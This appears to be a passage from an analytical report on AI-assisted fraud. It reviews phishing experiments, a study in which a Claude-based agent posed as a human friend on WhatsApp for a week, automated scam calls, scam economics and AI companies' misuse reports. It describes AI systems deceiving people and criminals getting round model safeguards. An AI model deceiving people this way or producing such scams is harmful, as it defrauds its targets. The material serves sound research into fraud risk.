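In Braunschweig, the AI's emails were unexpectedly less convincing to the people it had the most information about. Those with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the AI's emails, about half the rate of everyone else, and personalised emails did hardly better with them than a generic message.

To find the reason, Czybik and colleagues compared the wording of the web text with that of the profile the AI wrote from it, and then compared the profile with the email. When the AI had little information, it repeated the few facts it had, so the email stayed close to something true about the recipient. When it had a lot, it paraphrased more, dropped details and drifted to other topics, so the email was vaguer.

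This is plausible, and the first step supports it fairly well, since long profiles shared much less vocabulary with their sources than short ones did. The second step gives weaker support. Typically, about 17% of the words in a long profile reappeared in the email, compared with 18% for the other profiles. A difference of one percentage point seems far too small to halve a click rate.

People with long profiles may also have differed from people with short ones. A professor with a long public record, for example, perhaps gets dubious conference invitations every week and has learned to ignore them. As a rough check, both groups clicked on the generic emails at the same 5.5% rate, which suggests that people with long profiles were no warier of phishing in general. But each of those rates is based on ten clicks, and someone who ignores conference invitations might still fall for a fake password-reset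 email.

The researchers sorted people by the length of the profile the AI had written, not by how much reliable information existed about them. They noticed that the AI sometimes blended people with similar names, so a long profile could contain more mistakes as well as more facts. To find out whether profile length itself makes a difference, someone would have to randomly assign similar people to receive messages based on either short or long versions of their profiles.

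It would be a mistake to tell people, based on this finding, that a large public footprint protects them. It comes from small models given five web pages and little guidance, and it may disappear with a better model that picks one good detail and builds the email around it.

### Studies in which people rate the emails

Some researchers avoid the problems of deception by showing people phishing emails and asking for their opinion. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who supplied details such as their job, duties, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o used these details to write phishing emails at four levels of detail, usually eight per person. The participants knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email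 or report it.

More detail made the emails somewhat more effective. Between the least and most detailed emails, the average rating rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of responses in which people chose to open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Among the other responses, reporting fell from 37% to 28% and deletion rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave that way at work, a security team would receive fewer reports of the most personalized attacks.

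The participants' comments may help explain the odd result in Braunschweig. They found an email convincing when its details fitted their work and suspicious when they didn't. One participant noticed that an email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of the job. A model with more facts to draw on has more chances to make that kind of mistake. Other participants objected that a colleague would have phoned or used the office chat program.

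Francia and colleagues did not include human-written emails, so they measured the effect of personalisation rather than of AI. Their participants also gave them accurate information that a stranger might struggle to find, including the name of a coworker and a current project. And people who say they would click are guessing what they would do.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with real ones. Language models wrote spear-phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 users, and 70 people then rated how suspicious emails looked on a five-point scale. Half the participants saw AI phishing and half saw real phishing, in both cases mixed with innocent emails. The AI phishing averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. Participants also found the AI phishing slightly less suspicious than the innocent emails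 shown with it, which averaged 3.11.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the AI. The real phishing came from a database of reported emails, so most of it had presumably already made somebody suspicious, and phishing that nobody noticed was left out. The innocent emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have looked strange to a reader today. The raters also judged messages written for somebody else, so they could not tell whether the personal details were right.

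Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues describe their study as a measure of perceived plausibility, not of success against real targets, so it can't be used to estimate how often people would fall for the emails. It does give good reason to stop relying on clumsy writing as a warning sign.

### A week of conversation

Email experiments test one message at a time, but a romance-baiting scam depends on weeks of chat. Gressel and colleagues made an AI system that could build trust by itself and tested it for seven days. The insiders in their study knew of no other system that could do this.

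The researchers recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both to be human. One was a person from the university and the other was an AI agent. Both partners kept the conversations platonic and followed a week-long plan for building trust, which the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats.

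Much of the engineering went into making the agent seem less like a chatbot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the conversation, and other parts of the system split long replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the chat after a silence. The agent also kept summaries of earlier days to refer back to. It still made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, but people accepted excuses such as that it was being forgetful that day.

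On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people in the final analysis, 10 (46%) installed it for the AI and 4 (18%) for the human. The volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and less certain for reliability. They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

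Having every volunteer talk to both partners was a good choice for such a small study, because people who trust easily count equally on both sides. Even so, the app result could be luck, and its strength depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of the four did, the figure is about 18%. The trust scores are firmer evidence, since chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

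The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. Some people will install one and not the other regardless of who asks. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have removed the problem.

A more basic limitation is that the human partners may not represent real scammers well. They had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their normal jobs. They lacked a scammer's months of practice and weren't threatened with violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the partners' performance as a conservative estimate of what a real syndicate can do. The experiment therefore shows that an AI outdid briefly trained university staff, but not whether it would outdo an experienced fraudster.

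The AI's advantage counts as execution uplift even if it came only from attentiveness, and whether or not any single message was better than a person's. Participants praised the AI as a good listener, and one called talking to it almost addictive. An agent that never gets bored or busy would have the same advantage in a real scam.

The seven days covered only the trust-building stage. The researchers required the volunteers to keep talking, whereas many real targets ignore the first message. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers judged unrelated to the study. Installing a free app is also far less risky than transferring one's savings. The results support the modest claim that, by early 2025, an AI could pass as a human friend for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it, and could win at least as much trust as an amateur could. They don't support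 using 46% as the success rate of an automated scam.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The signs had evidently been there all week, and some participants had wondered about them at the time but dismissed their suspicions. An experiment that asks people to tell human from machine could therefore badly underestimate how often people mistake a machine for a person when nobody has raised the question.

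### Phone calls and older people

Voice calls have had less testing. Figueiredo (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, describes ViKing, a system that conducts scam phone calls by itself ("vishing" is phishing by voice). It converts the other person's speech to text, uses a language model to decide how to answer, and speaks the reply. In a controlled experiment with 240 participants, ViKing persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including people who had been explicitly warned about such calls.

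This shows that an AI can run a whole scam call and that a warning doesn't protect everyone. Measuring how much AI adds would require randomly assigning participants to either an AI caller or a human caller working from the same script. It would also help to know whether listeners noticed anything odd about the voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines this because earlier work on automated scam calls had concentrated on whether the attack succeeded, how it got past safeguards and what it cost. Neither measurement would fully cover the scams that cause the most alarm, in which the caller imitates the voice of someone the victim knows. Testing those would require imitating voices that participants know, which would be ethically difficult.

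All these experiments provide little evidence about older people. Heiding's volunteers came from universities and the surrounding areas, and Czybik and colleagues had no demographic information about the staff in their study. The conversation study's volunteers ranged in age from 18 to over 65, but there were only 22 of them, too few to analyze by age group.

Francia and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of age. Their participants were all employed and aged 19 to 69, with an average age of 37. Even the oldest participants, who were calmly rating emails they knew to be fake, are a poor guide to how a retired 80-year-old would respond to an urgent call imitating his grandson's voice.

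## Working out what an attack costs per victim

An AI's messages can be less convincing than a person's and still do more harm, if they are cheap enough to send to many more people. To find out whether they do, an assessor can split expected harm, the average loss to expect in a year, into four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

Suppose 200 fraudsters each make 5,000 attempts a year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1,000 (the numbers are invented). The expected harm is $1 million a year. If AI lets each fraudster make ten times as many attempts but halves the success rate, the figure rises to $5 million.

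The factors have to use consistent definitions of an attempt and a success. If an attempt is an email, a success is a theft that began with that email. An assessor who multiplied a 54% click rate by the average loss from fraud would be counting every click as a theft.

Information uplift can raise the number of attackers by bringing in newcomers who didn't know how to start. Execution uplift can do the same, but it also lets each attacker make more attempts, and it raises the success rate if the AI deceives people better than the attacker would have. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use "volume uplift" for more attackers or attempts and "efficacy uplift" for a higher success rate. They also use "target uplift" for the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, which mainly raises the loss per success.

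### Estimating the factors

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, used this formula to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers with little or no help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

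Nine cybersecurity experts made the second set of estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and then estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements.

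Multiplying the experts' best guesses for each factor could badly underestimate the harm. For example, if an expert sees a 90% chance of ten attempts a year and a 10% chance of a hundred, the best guess is ten but the average is 19. Murray and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert thought plausible, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. With the human experts' estimates, a few extreme results pulled the average above the middle half of all results.

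Two of the nine models involve phishing, and both concern attacks on organisations. One covers amateurs who use social engineering and business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as someone such as a boss or supplier to get a payment. The other covers criminals who phish for passwords and sell the access. None of the nine covers romance baiting, other scams on private individuals, or influence campaigns.

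Of the nine risk models, the amateur phishing model showed the largest uplift from the AI available in late 2025, but this is weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which humans also assessed, the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The risk models also represent an AI's ability by its scores on Cybench and BountyBench, which test hacking skill but not deception, so the phishing result is a language model's guess at how much an AI that is good at hacking would help with phishing. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no test of social engineering, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

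### The price of a click

For phishing emails, measurements can replace some of the guesses. Czybik and colleagues recorded what their AI spear phishing emails cost to produce. Writing 4,010 of them took 50.5 hours on one graphics processor, or about 45 seconds each. Renting the processor would cost about $100 and the web searches cost $20, so each email cost about 3 cents. At a 10% click rate, that is 30 cents per click. (The paper's introduction instead gives $150 for 3,310 people, which would make it 45 cents.)

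The human expert in the same study spent seven minutes on each email and got a click rate of 24.2%, so each click took about 29 minutes of work. The cost of that time depends on the writer's wage. In their analysis of phishing profits, Heiding and colleagues use hourly wages of $34.55 for an average US worker, $2.25 for the global average and $62 for a machine-learning engineer, which is a reasonable proxy for an expert's wage. The table applies these wages to the Braunschweig results. Its last column uses Heiding and colleagues' middle assumption that 2.35% of clicks make money for the attacker.

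| Who writes the email | Cost per click | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.30 | $13 |
| Person at $62 an hour | $29.89 | $1,272 |
| Person at $34.55 an hour | $16.66 | $709 |
| Person at $2.25 an hour | $1.08 | $46 |

Each click costs about 100 times as much with the expert as with the AI, but less than four times as much with the worker paid $2.25 an hour. A person paid about 62 cents an hour would cost the same per click as the AI. A trafficked worker's cost is hard to place on this scale because the syndicate mainly pays for food, housing and guards instead of a normal wage.

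The comparison favours cheap labour because it assumes the worker writes as well as a senior security researcher. If the worker's emails only matched the AI's 10% click rate, each click would take 70 minutes and cost $2.63, nearly nine times the AI's cost per click.

But an AI system has to be built first. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a tool like theirs takes about 260 hours to develop, which costs $16,120 at an engineer's wage. A gang that would otherwise pay experts $62 an hour would recover this after about 5,500 emails, while one that pays workers $2.25 an hour would need about 205,000. Coding agents have probably made such tools cheaper to build since then, but this difference is consistent with what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, who heard that trafficked workers still cost less than full automation.

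A syndicate can also combine the two. *ScamGPT* (2025) describes one whose captive workers use language models to tailor messages to each victim. At $2.25 an hour, a minute spent checking an AI's draft adds less than 4 cents to the cost of an email.

The 2.35% is the least reliable number in the table. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing link makes money, so they used the median share of clicks that lead to a sale in legitimate marketing. Their low and high values are 0.6% and 7.9%, and they assume that each success brings in $136. At the low value, each victim would cost about $181 with the $2.25 worker, which is more than the attack brings in, but only $50 with the AI. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that these costs leave out the work of turning a click into money.

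The average cost per click doesn't show what personalisation adds, because some people would have clicked on a generic email anyway. Among Braunschweig staff with public profiles, 10.4% clicked on the AI's personalised emails and 5.9% on generic ones. Personalising cost 3 cents per person and gained 4.5 clicks per hundred people, or about 66 cents for each extra click. (Using the 3.9% click rate for everyone who got a generic email gives 49 cents, but that compares different kinds of people.) Heiding and colleagues' middle assumption is that a click is worth $3.20 to the attacker, well above that cost, while their low assumption of 82 cents leaves a profit of only about 16 cents per extra click.

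Those emails also went to a university whose spam filter was set to let them through. In bulk spam, where hardly anyone responds, even 3 cents per recipient can be far too much. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the costs and returns of targeted and bulk attacks in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Slides about that paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), give an example in which personalising makes an attack 4.5 times as productive but is worth doing only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost per recipient. Three cents is 1,500 times that. At this price, AI personalisation therefore suits an attacker trying to get into one organisation much better than a spammer with a hundred million addresses.

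### Which targets are worth pursuing

Herley's work starts from a puzzle: most people are careless about security, yet few come to harm in any given year. His explanation depends on how an attack's cost grows. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Here C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Bulk phishing is scalable, but spear phishing isn't, because someone has to research each target. The long correspondence that follows when someone answers a scam email isn't scalable either. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley and Dinei Florêncio illustrate the difference with security questions. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is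 worth.

AI makes spear phishing more scalable. If a tool costs $16,120 to build and 3 cents per email to run, doubling the number of emails from 4,010 to 8,020 adds less than 1% to the total cost. The running cost exceeds the build cost only after about half a million emails.

Conversation was the other expensive part, and *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses its cost to explain why so many scam emails are absurd. In a website's collection of emails offering a share of a fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned some other West African country, although many people associate Nigeria with this scam. Scammers invent their stories, so they could easily have named a less suspicious country.

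Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes up the scammer's time. A plausible email would draw replies from many people who later became suspicious and never paid. An absurd email puts these people off at the start, so most of those who reply are unusually trusting.

The condition for pursuing someone follows from comparing gains with losses. Let p be the chance that the person pays, G the scammer's net gain if they do, and C the cost of a conversation that fails. The expected profit is

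p × G − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when

p > C / (G + C)

If a successful conversation costs as much as a failed one, G + C is the amount the victim hands over. A person is then worth pursuing if their chance of paying is greater than the cost of the conversation divided by the amount they would pay. If 1% of people would pay, talking to everyone is profitable only when the net gain from a victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

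Scammers can't observe p, so they have to guess who will pay, and guessing gets much harder when victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can tell a likely payer from a non-payer 90% of the time. When one person in ten would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of those who would. When only one in a hundred would, a much larger share of the people who look promising won't pay, so the scammer has to be more selective and reaches 34% of those who would. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

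This is an economic argument, and Herley did not compare the profits from absurd and plausible emails. Scammers may simply copy wording that has worked for others, which could lead them to the same absurd emails without anyone doing the calculation.

### When conversation becomes cheap

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (April 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan apply Herley's argument to language models. They argue that experiments on whether AI writes better phishing emails miss the main danger, because the work of persuading people after they reply is what limits scams. With a language model, they write, one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, and more people would fall for a subtle, adaptable scammer than for a Nigerian king with a fortune to give away.

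Lower costs widen the pool of people worth targeting, even if the AI is no more persuasive than a person. In an invented example, each victim pays $2,000, and a conversation costs $100 when a person conducts it and $2 when an AI does. The minimum chance of paying that makes a target worth pursuing is then 5% for a person and 0.1% for an AI.

| People who reply | Chance that each pays | Expected victims | Worth $100 each? | Worth $2 each? |
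|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | No | Yes |

The human scammers pursue only the first group and find 10 victims, while the AI can pursue all three and find 40. Even if the AI were only half as persuasive as a person, it could find 10 victims in the first two groups for $2,200 instead of $10,000.

Once conversations cost $2, the scammer also has less reason to put off doubtful people with an absurd opening. If Herley was right, scam emails should become more plausible as AI takes over the replies. But such a change would be hard to use as a test of his theory, because AI also makes plausible emails easier to write.

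Cheaper conversations may also attract more attackers by making them less likely to run out of money before their first success. Herley describes a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. Even if each success brings in $20,000, the scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget would cover 50,000 attempts, and the scammer would almost certainly find at least one victim.

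Schneier and Raghavan were making a forecast, and two years later the insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study still knew of no system that ran a whole scam. The economic logic still holds, but the $2 per conversation in the example covers everything needed to bring a victim to the point of paying, and nobody has published that cost for a real automated scam.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

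If attempts rose tenfold, the other three factors in the harm formula would also change, because attackers target the same victims and use the same services. It is easy to overlook this and multiply only the number of attempts.

The number of potential victims is limited. Someone who has already lost their savings has none left to steal, and a person who gets ten investment offers a week may start ignoring them all. Later attempts therefore tend to succeed less often than the first ones.

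When targets are scarce, the cheaper method can be less profitable. With a click worth $3.20, an AI email in the Braunschweig study would have earned about 30 cents per recipient after costs. An email by a $2.25 worker who wrote as well as the researcher would have earned 51 cents, because many more people clicked on the researcher's emails. A gang with a short list of targets and cheap, skilled writers would earn more by having them write the emails, at least if the alternative were an AI as weak as the one in that study.

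Competition also reduces returns. Herley points out that scalable attacks are highly visible, so they attract rivals and defenders. If AI makes a scam profitable for one gang, others can copy it and approach the same people. Each gang then finds fewer victims for the same effort, and some may give up. Total harm could still rise, but multiplying the first gang's profits by the number of gangs would overestimate the increase.

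Defences adapt too, though perhaps slowly. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits they calculate may not last once people respond to AI phishing. Murray and colleagues leave such responses out of their models because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. In testing, the university's commercial filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 Braunschweig emails, but Czybik and colleagues note that the repeated sender names could have exposed the campaign once someone noticed the pattern. An attacker would then have to pay for new identities, which the 3 cents doesn't include.

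Some volunteers waste scammers' time by posing as promising victims, a tactic that may become less effective. Herley showed that adding false prospects could sharply reduce the number of real victims a scammer finds. But a scammer loses much less on a wasted $2 conversation than on a wasted $100 one, so the volunteers would probably have to automate their side as well.

Finally, stolen passwords and promised payments are worth little to a gang that can't collect the money. Herley notes that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need money mules, people who receive the stolen money and forward it in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is usable only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. When mules are scarce, stealing more passwords mostly lowers the price of each one. Cryptocurrency makes mules less necessary, because no bank can reverse the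 payment, but the gang still needs someone to launder it.

However, a limit on cashing out doesn't necessarily limit the harm. A gang that can collect from only 120 victims a month can still use cheap AI conversations to find the 120 with the most money. The average loss per victim would then rise even though the number of victims stayed the same.

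## What fraudsters have been seen doing with AI

If automated conversation is as cheap as the calculations suggest, some gangs should already be using it. Evidence of what they do comes from AI companies that ban accounts, police forces, firms that trace cryptocurrency, and researchers who read criminals' forums. In most of the fraud cases these sources describe, people run the scam and use AI to translate, write copy or edit pictures. In a few, AI also handles part of the conversation. None shows AI running an entire fraud against a private individual, from the first message to laundering the money, without human help.

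### From translating messages to running several steps

AI companies' reports repeatedly describe fraudsters using AI to write and translate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, apparently from Cambodia, that translated and wrote comments for a romance-baiting network on X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and messages to victims. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used Claude to write emotionally fluent replies for romance scammers.

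Some fraudsters target employers. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes apparently deceptive applications for IT jobs, supported by AI-written materials. By the October edition, OpenAI had seen enough cases to conclude that the people it banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Insiders from the scam compounds gave the same impression.

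Faked voices and faces are less common in these reports but cause more alarm. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes a rise in fake kidnappings, in which criminals send AI-generated pictures or videos of a relative and demand a ransom. It also warns that ten seconds of audio is enough to make a convincing clone of a voice, citing a press release from Group-IB, a security company. The press release is evidence of what the tools can do, not of how often criminals succeed with them.

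Fraudsters have also begun to automate some of their conversations with targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff prompted ChatGPT to produce some messages and used an automated chatbot for others, and OpenAI calls the scheme "semi-automated". That seems to go further than the greeting bots some compound insiders had heard of. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), other accounts that OpenAI banned had posed as law firms and US officials. INTERPOL says one use of a fake law firm is to contact people who have already lost money and offer to recover it.

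The clearest evidence of AI running several steps with little direction comes from computer intrusions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage group whose AI agent scanned networks, broke into a server, collected login credentials and used them to reach other systems. People set the strategy and directed the final download of data.

INTERPOL makes a much broader claim, that "agentic AI" can plan and carry out fraud campaigns from start to finish, citing Anthropic's August 2025 report. The steps INTERPOL lists include infiltrating systems, choosing valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. These steps describe serious extortion by computer intrusion, but they don't show that an agent can keep up a romance scam for two months and collect the money.

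### The Arup video call

The best-known fraud using faked faces took place in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call in which the financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

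Hong Kong police announced the case that February without naming the company. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. So the loss and the use of faked media are well established.

How the fraudsters made the call is less certain. A senior police officer said he believed they had downloaded existing videos and used AI to add voices. Police said the figures on screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting, with no real interaction. On this account, the call was closer to a prepared video than to the live impersonation people often describe when they retell the case.

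The employee was already suspicious, so the case is good evidence that faked video can overcome a specific doubt. It is weaker evidence that AI made a theft of this size possible. In 2015, Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, reported losing $46.7 million to fraudsters who impersonated employees and sent its finance department false payment requests. This was long before convincing fake video calls were possible. The Arup fraudsters also needed knowledge of the company, bank accounts to receive the money and a way to move it on.

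### A scam network in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes much more routine work by users of a network of ChatGPT accounts, which the company banned after a lead from WhatsApp. The users ran several kinds of scam at once. Some posed as romantic partners and steered targets into fake cryptocurrency or gold trading, while others offered bogus gambling bonuses or posed as police officers collecting fines for invented crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages and to produce images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens.

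The network also used ChatGPT for office work. Users drafted staff announcements with it, translated messages between colleagues, and kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They also used it to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, a Cambodian border city, that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

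OpenAI could see what these users asked for and what the model produced, so the uses are well documented. It inferred the location, rating Cambodia "very likely" and the Poipet area "likely." It estimates from the scammers' own messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Users also mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this, and nobody knows the total losses. OpenAI also could not tell whether any particular worker was there by force.

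An AI company's records also can't show whether a target paid because of something ChatGPT wrote or would have paid after reading a clumsier translation. The AI did the work of a translator, a graphic designer and a clerk. This counts as execution uplift because targets read its words and saw its pictures, but a gang with money could have hired people for all three jobs.

### Anthropic's map of misuse

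A handful of cases can't show which uses are common, so Guru and colleagues tried to count them across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, summarised what each had done, and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against computer systems. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

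An "action" in the larger number seems to mean roughly that one account used one technique, whether once or a thousand times, so the number is probably not a count of attacks. It works out at 16.7 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques.

Each account also has a risk score out of 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
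- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for tools that can automate actions.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors instead. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent has built working malware but has no known victim, and scores 30, 30 and 0 (the numbers are invented). Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition to notice such a user before anyone gets hurt. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

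The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The users Anthropic caught looked more worrying, but this doesn't show that they harmed more people. Guru and colleagues allow that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The map captures little of fraud, partly because of how the researchers chose the accounts. Anthropic had banned all of them under its cyber rules, so a user who only wrote romance messages would probably not be among them. The ATT&CK catalogue is also a poor fit for fraud. It has entries for phishing and for creating fake accounts, but "pig butchering" appears only in an entry for financial theft, together with ransomware and bank hacking. That single entry has to cover weeks of conversation, invented profits and bogus withdrawal fees, while MITRE defines 64 techniques for evading defences. MITRE's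 Fight Fraud Framework would be a better fit.

For the same reasons, the 8.6% fall in phishing that Guru and colleagues report between the two halves is weak evidence of a fall in phishing in general. Phishers may have moved to another company's model, or Anthropic may have caught a different mix of users.

Even a better list of techniques would not show whether an AI agent links the steps together, which matters most for scale. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Its agent set it apart from them. In fraud, a worker who pastes in one AI-written reply could have the same list of techniques as a system that answers 500 victims by itself.

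### What an AI company cannot see

Reports by AI companies leave out gangs that use no AI, so they can make AI look more important to fraud than it is. They can also understate how common AI-enabled fraud is, because each company sees only its own users and reports only those it catches.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious actors rarely stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI might therefore see a gang translating its scripts but never learn that the gang used other software to fake a video call. When a gang runs a freely available model on its own computers, no company monitors how it uses the model.

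Users who only want a friendly message translated or reworded are also hard to catch. The Cambodian investigation began with information from WhatsApp, and the compound insiders used ChatGPT daily, which suggests that many such users went unnoticed at the time.

A rise in bans is therefore hard to interpret. If a company caught one scammer in ten one year and one in five the next, its bans would double even if the number of scammers stayed the same.

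The same difficulty affects a reassuring estimate from OpenAI, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. Users who paste in a suspicious text and ask whether it is a scam are easy to count, but a scammer's translation request can look like anyone else's. One translated script can also go to thousands of people, so comparing the number of uses doesn't compare their effects.

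### What criminals tell one another

Criminals give a very different picture in their own discussions of AI, where they often express disappointment with it. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related terms. They found 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added material up to July 2026.

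Hughes and colleagues found a lot of talk about AI but little sign that it had turned beginners into hackers. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly rebuilt for crime, and the press covered them widely. Forum members often asked for free access but rarely described using the products successfully. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Members also complained that ways around the safeguards on mainstream models were getting harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. The researchers, who are sceptical of much of the AI industry's talk about risk, regard this as compelling evidence that safeguards hinder beginners.

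AI caught on more in schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. One member who sold content under a fake face described replying with a cloned voice and, in very specific cases, swapping the face on live video calls. Others were less impressed. One said a complicated question would expose a chatbot, and some thought victims had become so wary of automation that real human attention now sold for more. Another guessed that if 5,000 members copied a scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

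By early 2026, forum members were adopting Claude widely for coding, much as legitimate programmers were. Many then announced a finished project and complained that they couldn't make money from it. Scams offering forum members cheap access to Claude also became more common.

This evidence deserves as much weight as the companies' reports, but it concerns different people. Hughes and colleagues say their data are of little direct use for understanding commercial fraud, which more professional groups seem to run. They argue that if AI greatly helped with coding or running a criminal business, guides and services would have appeared on the forums. This argument is reasonable for the forums' own members, although they concede that people who use the tools well may have no reason to post about it.

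For scams, such a market does exist elsewhere. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that Chinese vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell scammers face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

Both descriptions can be right. A syndicate that already has staff, accounts, launderers and hundreds of conversations under way can benefit immediately from a better translator. A beginner on a forum has none of those things and can't get them from a chatbot.

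### Whether AI makes scams 4.5 times more profitable

Police assessments published in 2026 are more confident than the forum study that AI helps fraudsters. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and warns that generative AI lets fraudsters personalise their approaches. INTERPOL expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is more available and fraud is easy to get into. It based its risk projection on how member countries said they expect fraud to develop. These assessments reflect the opinions of people who see many cases, but they don't measure what AI adds.

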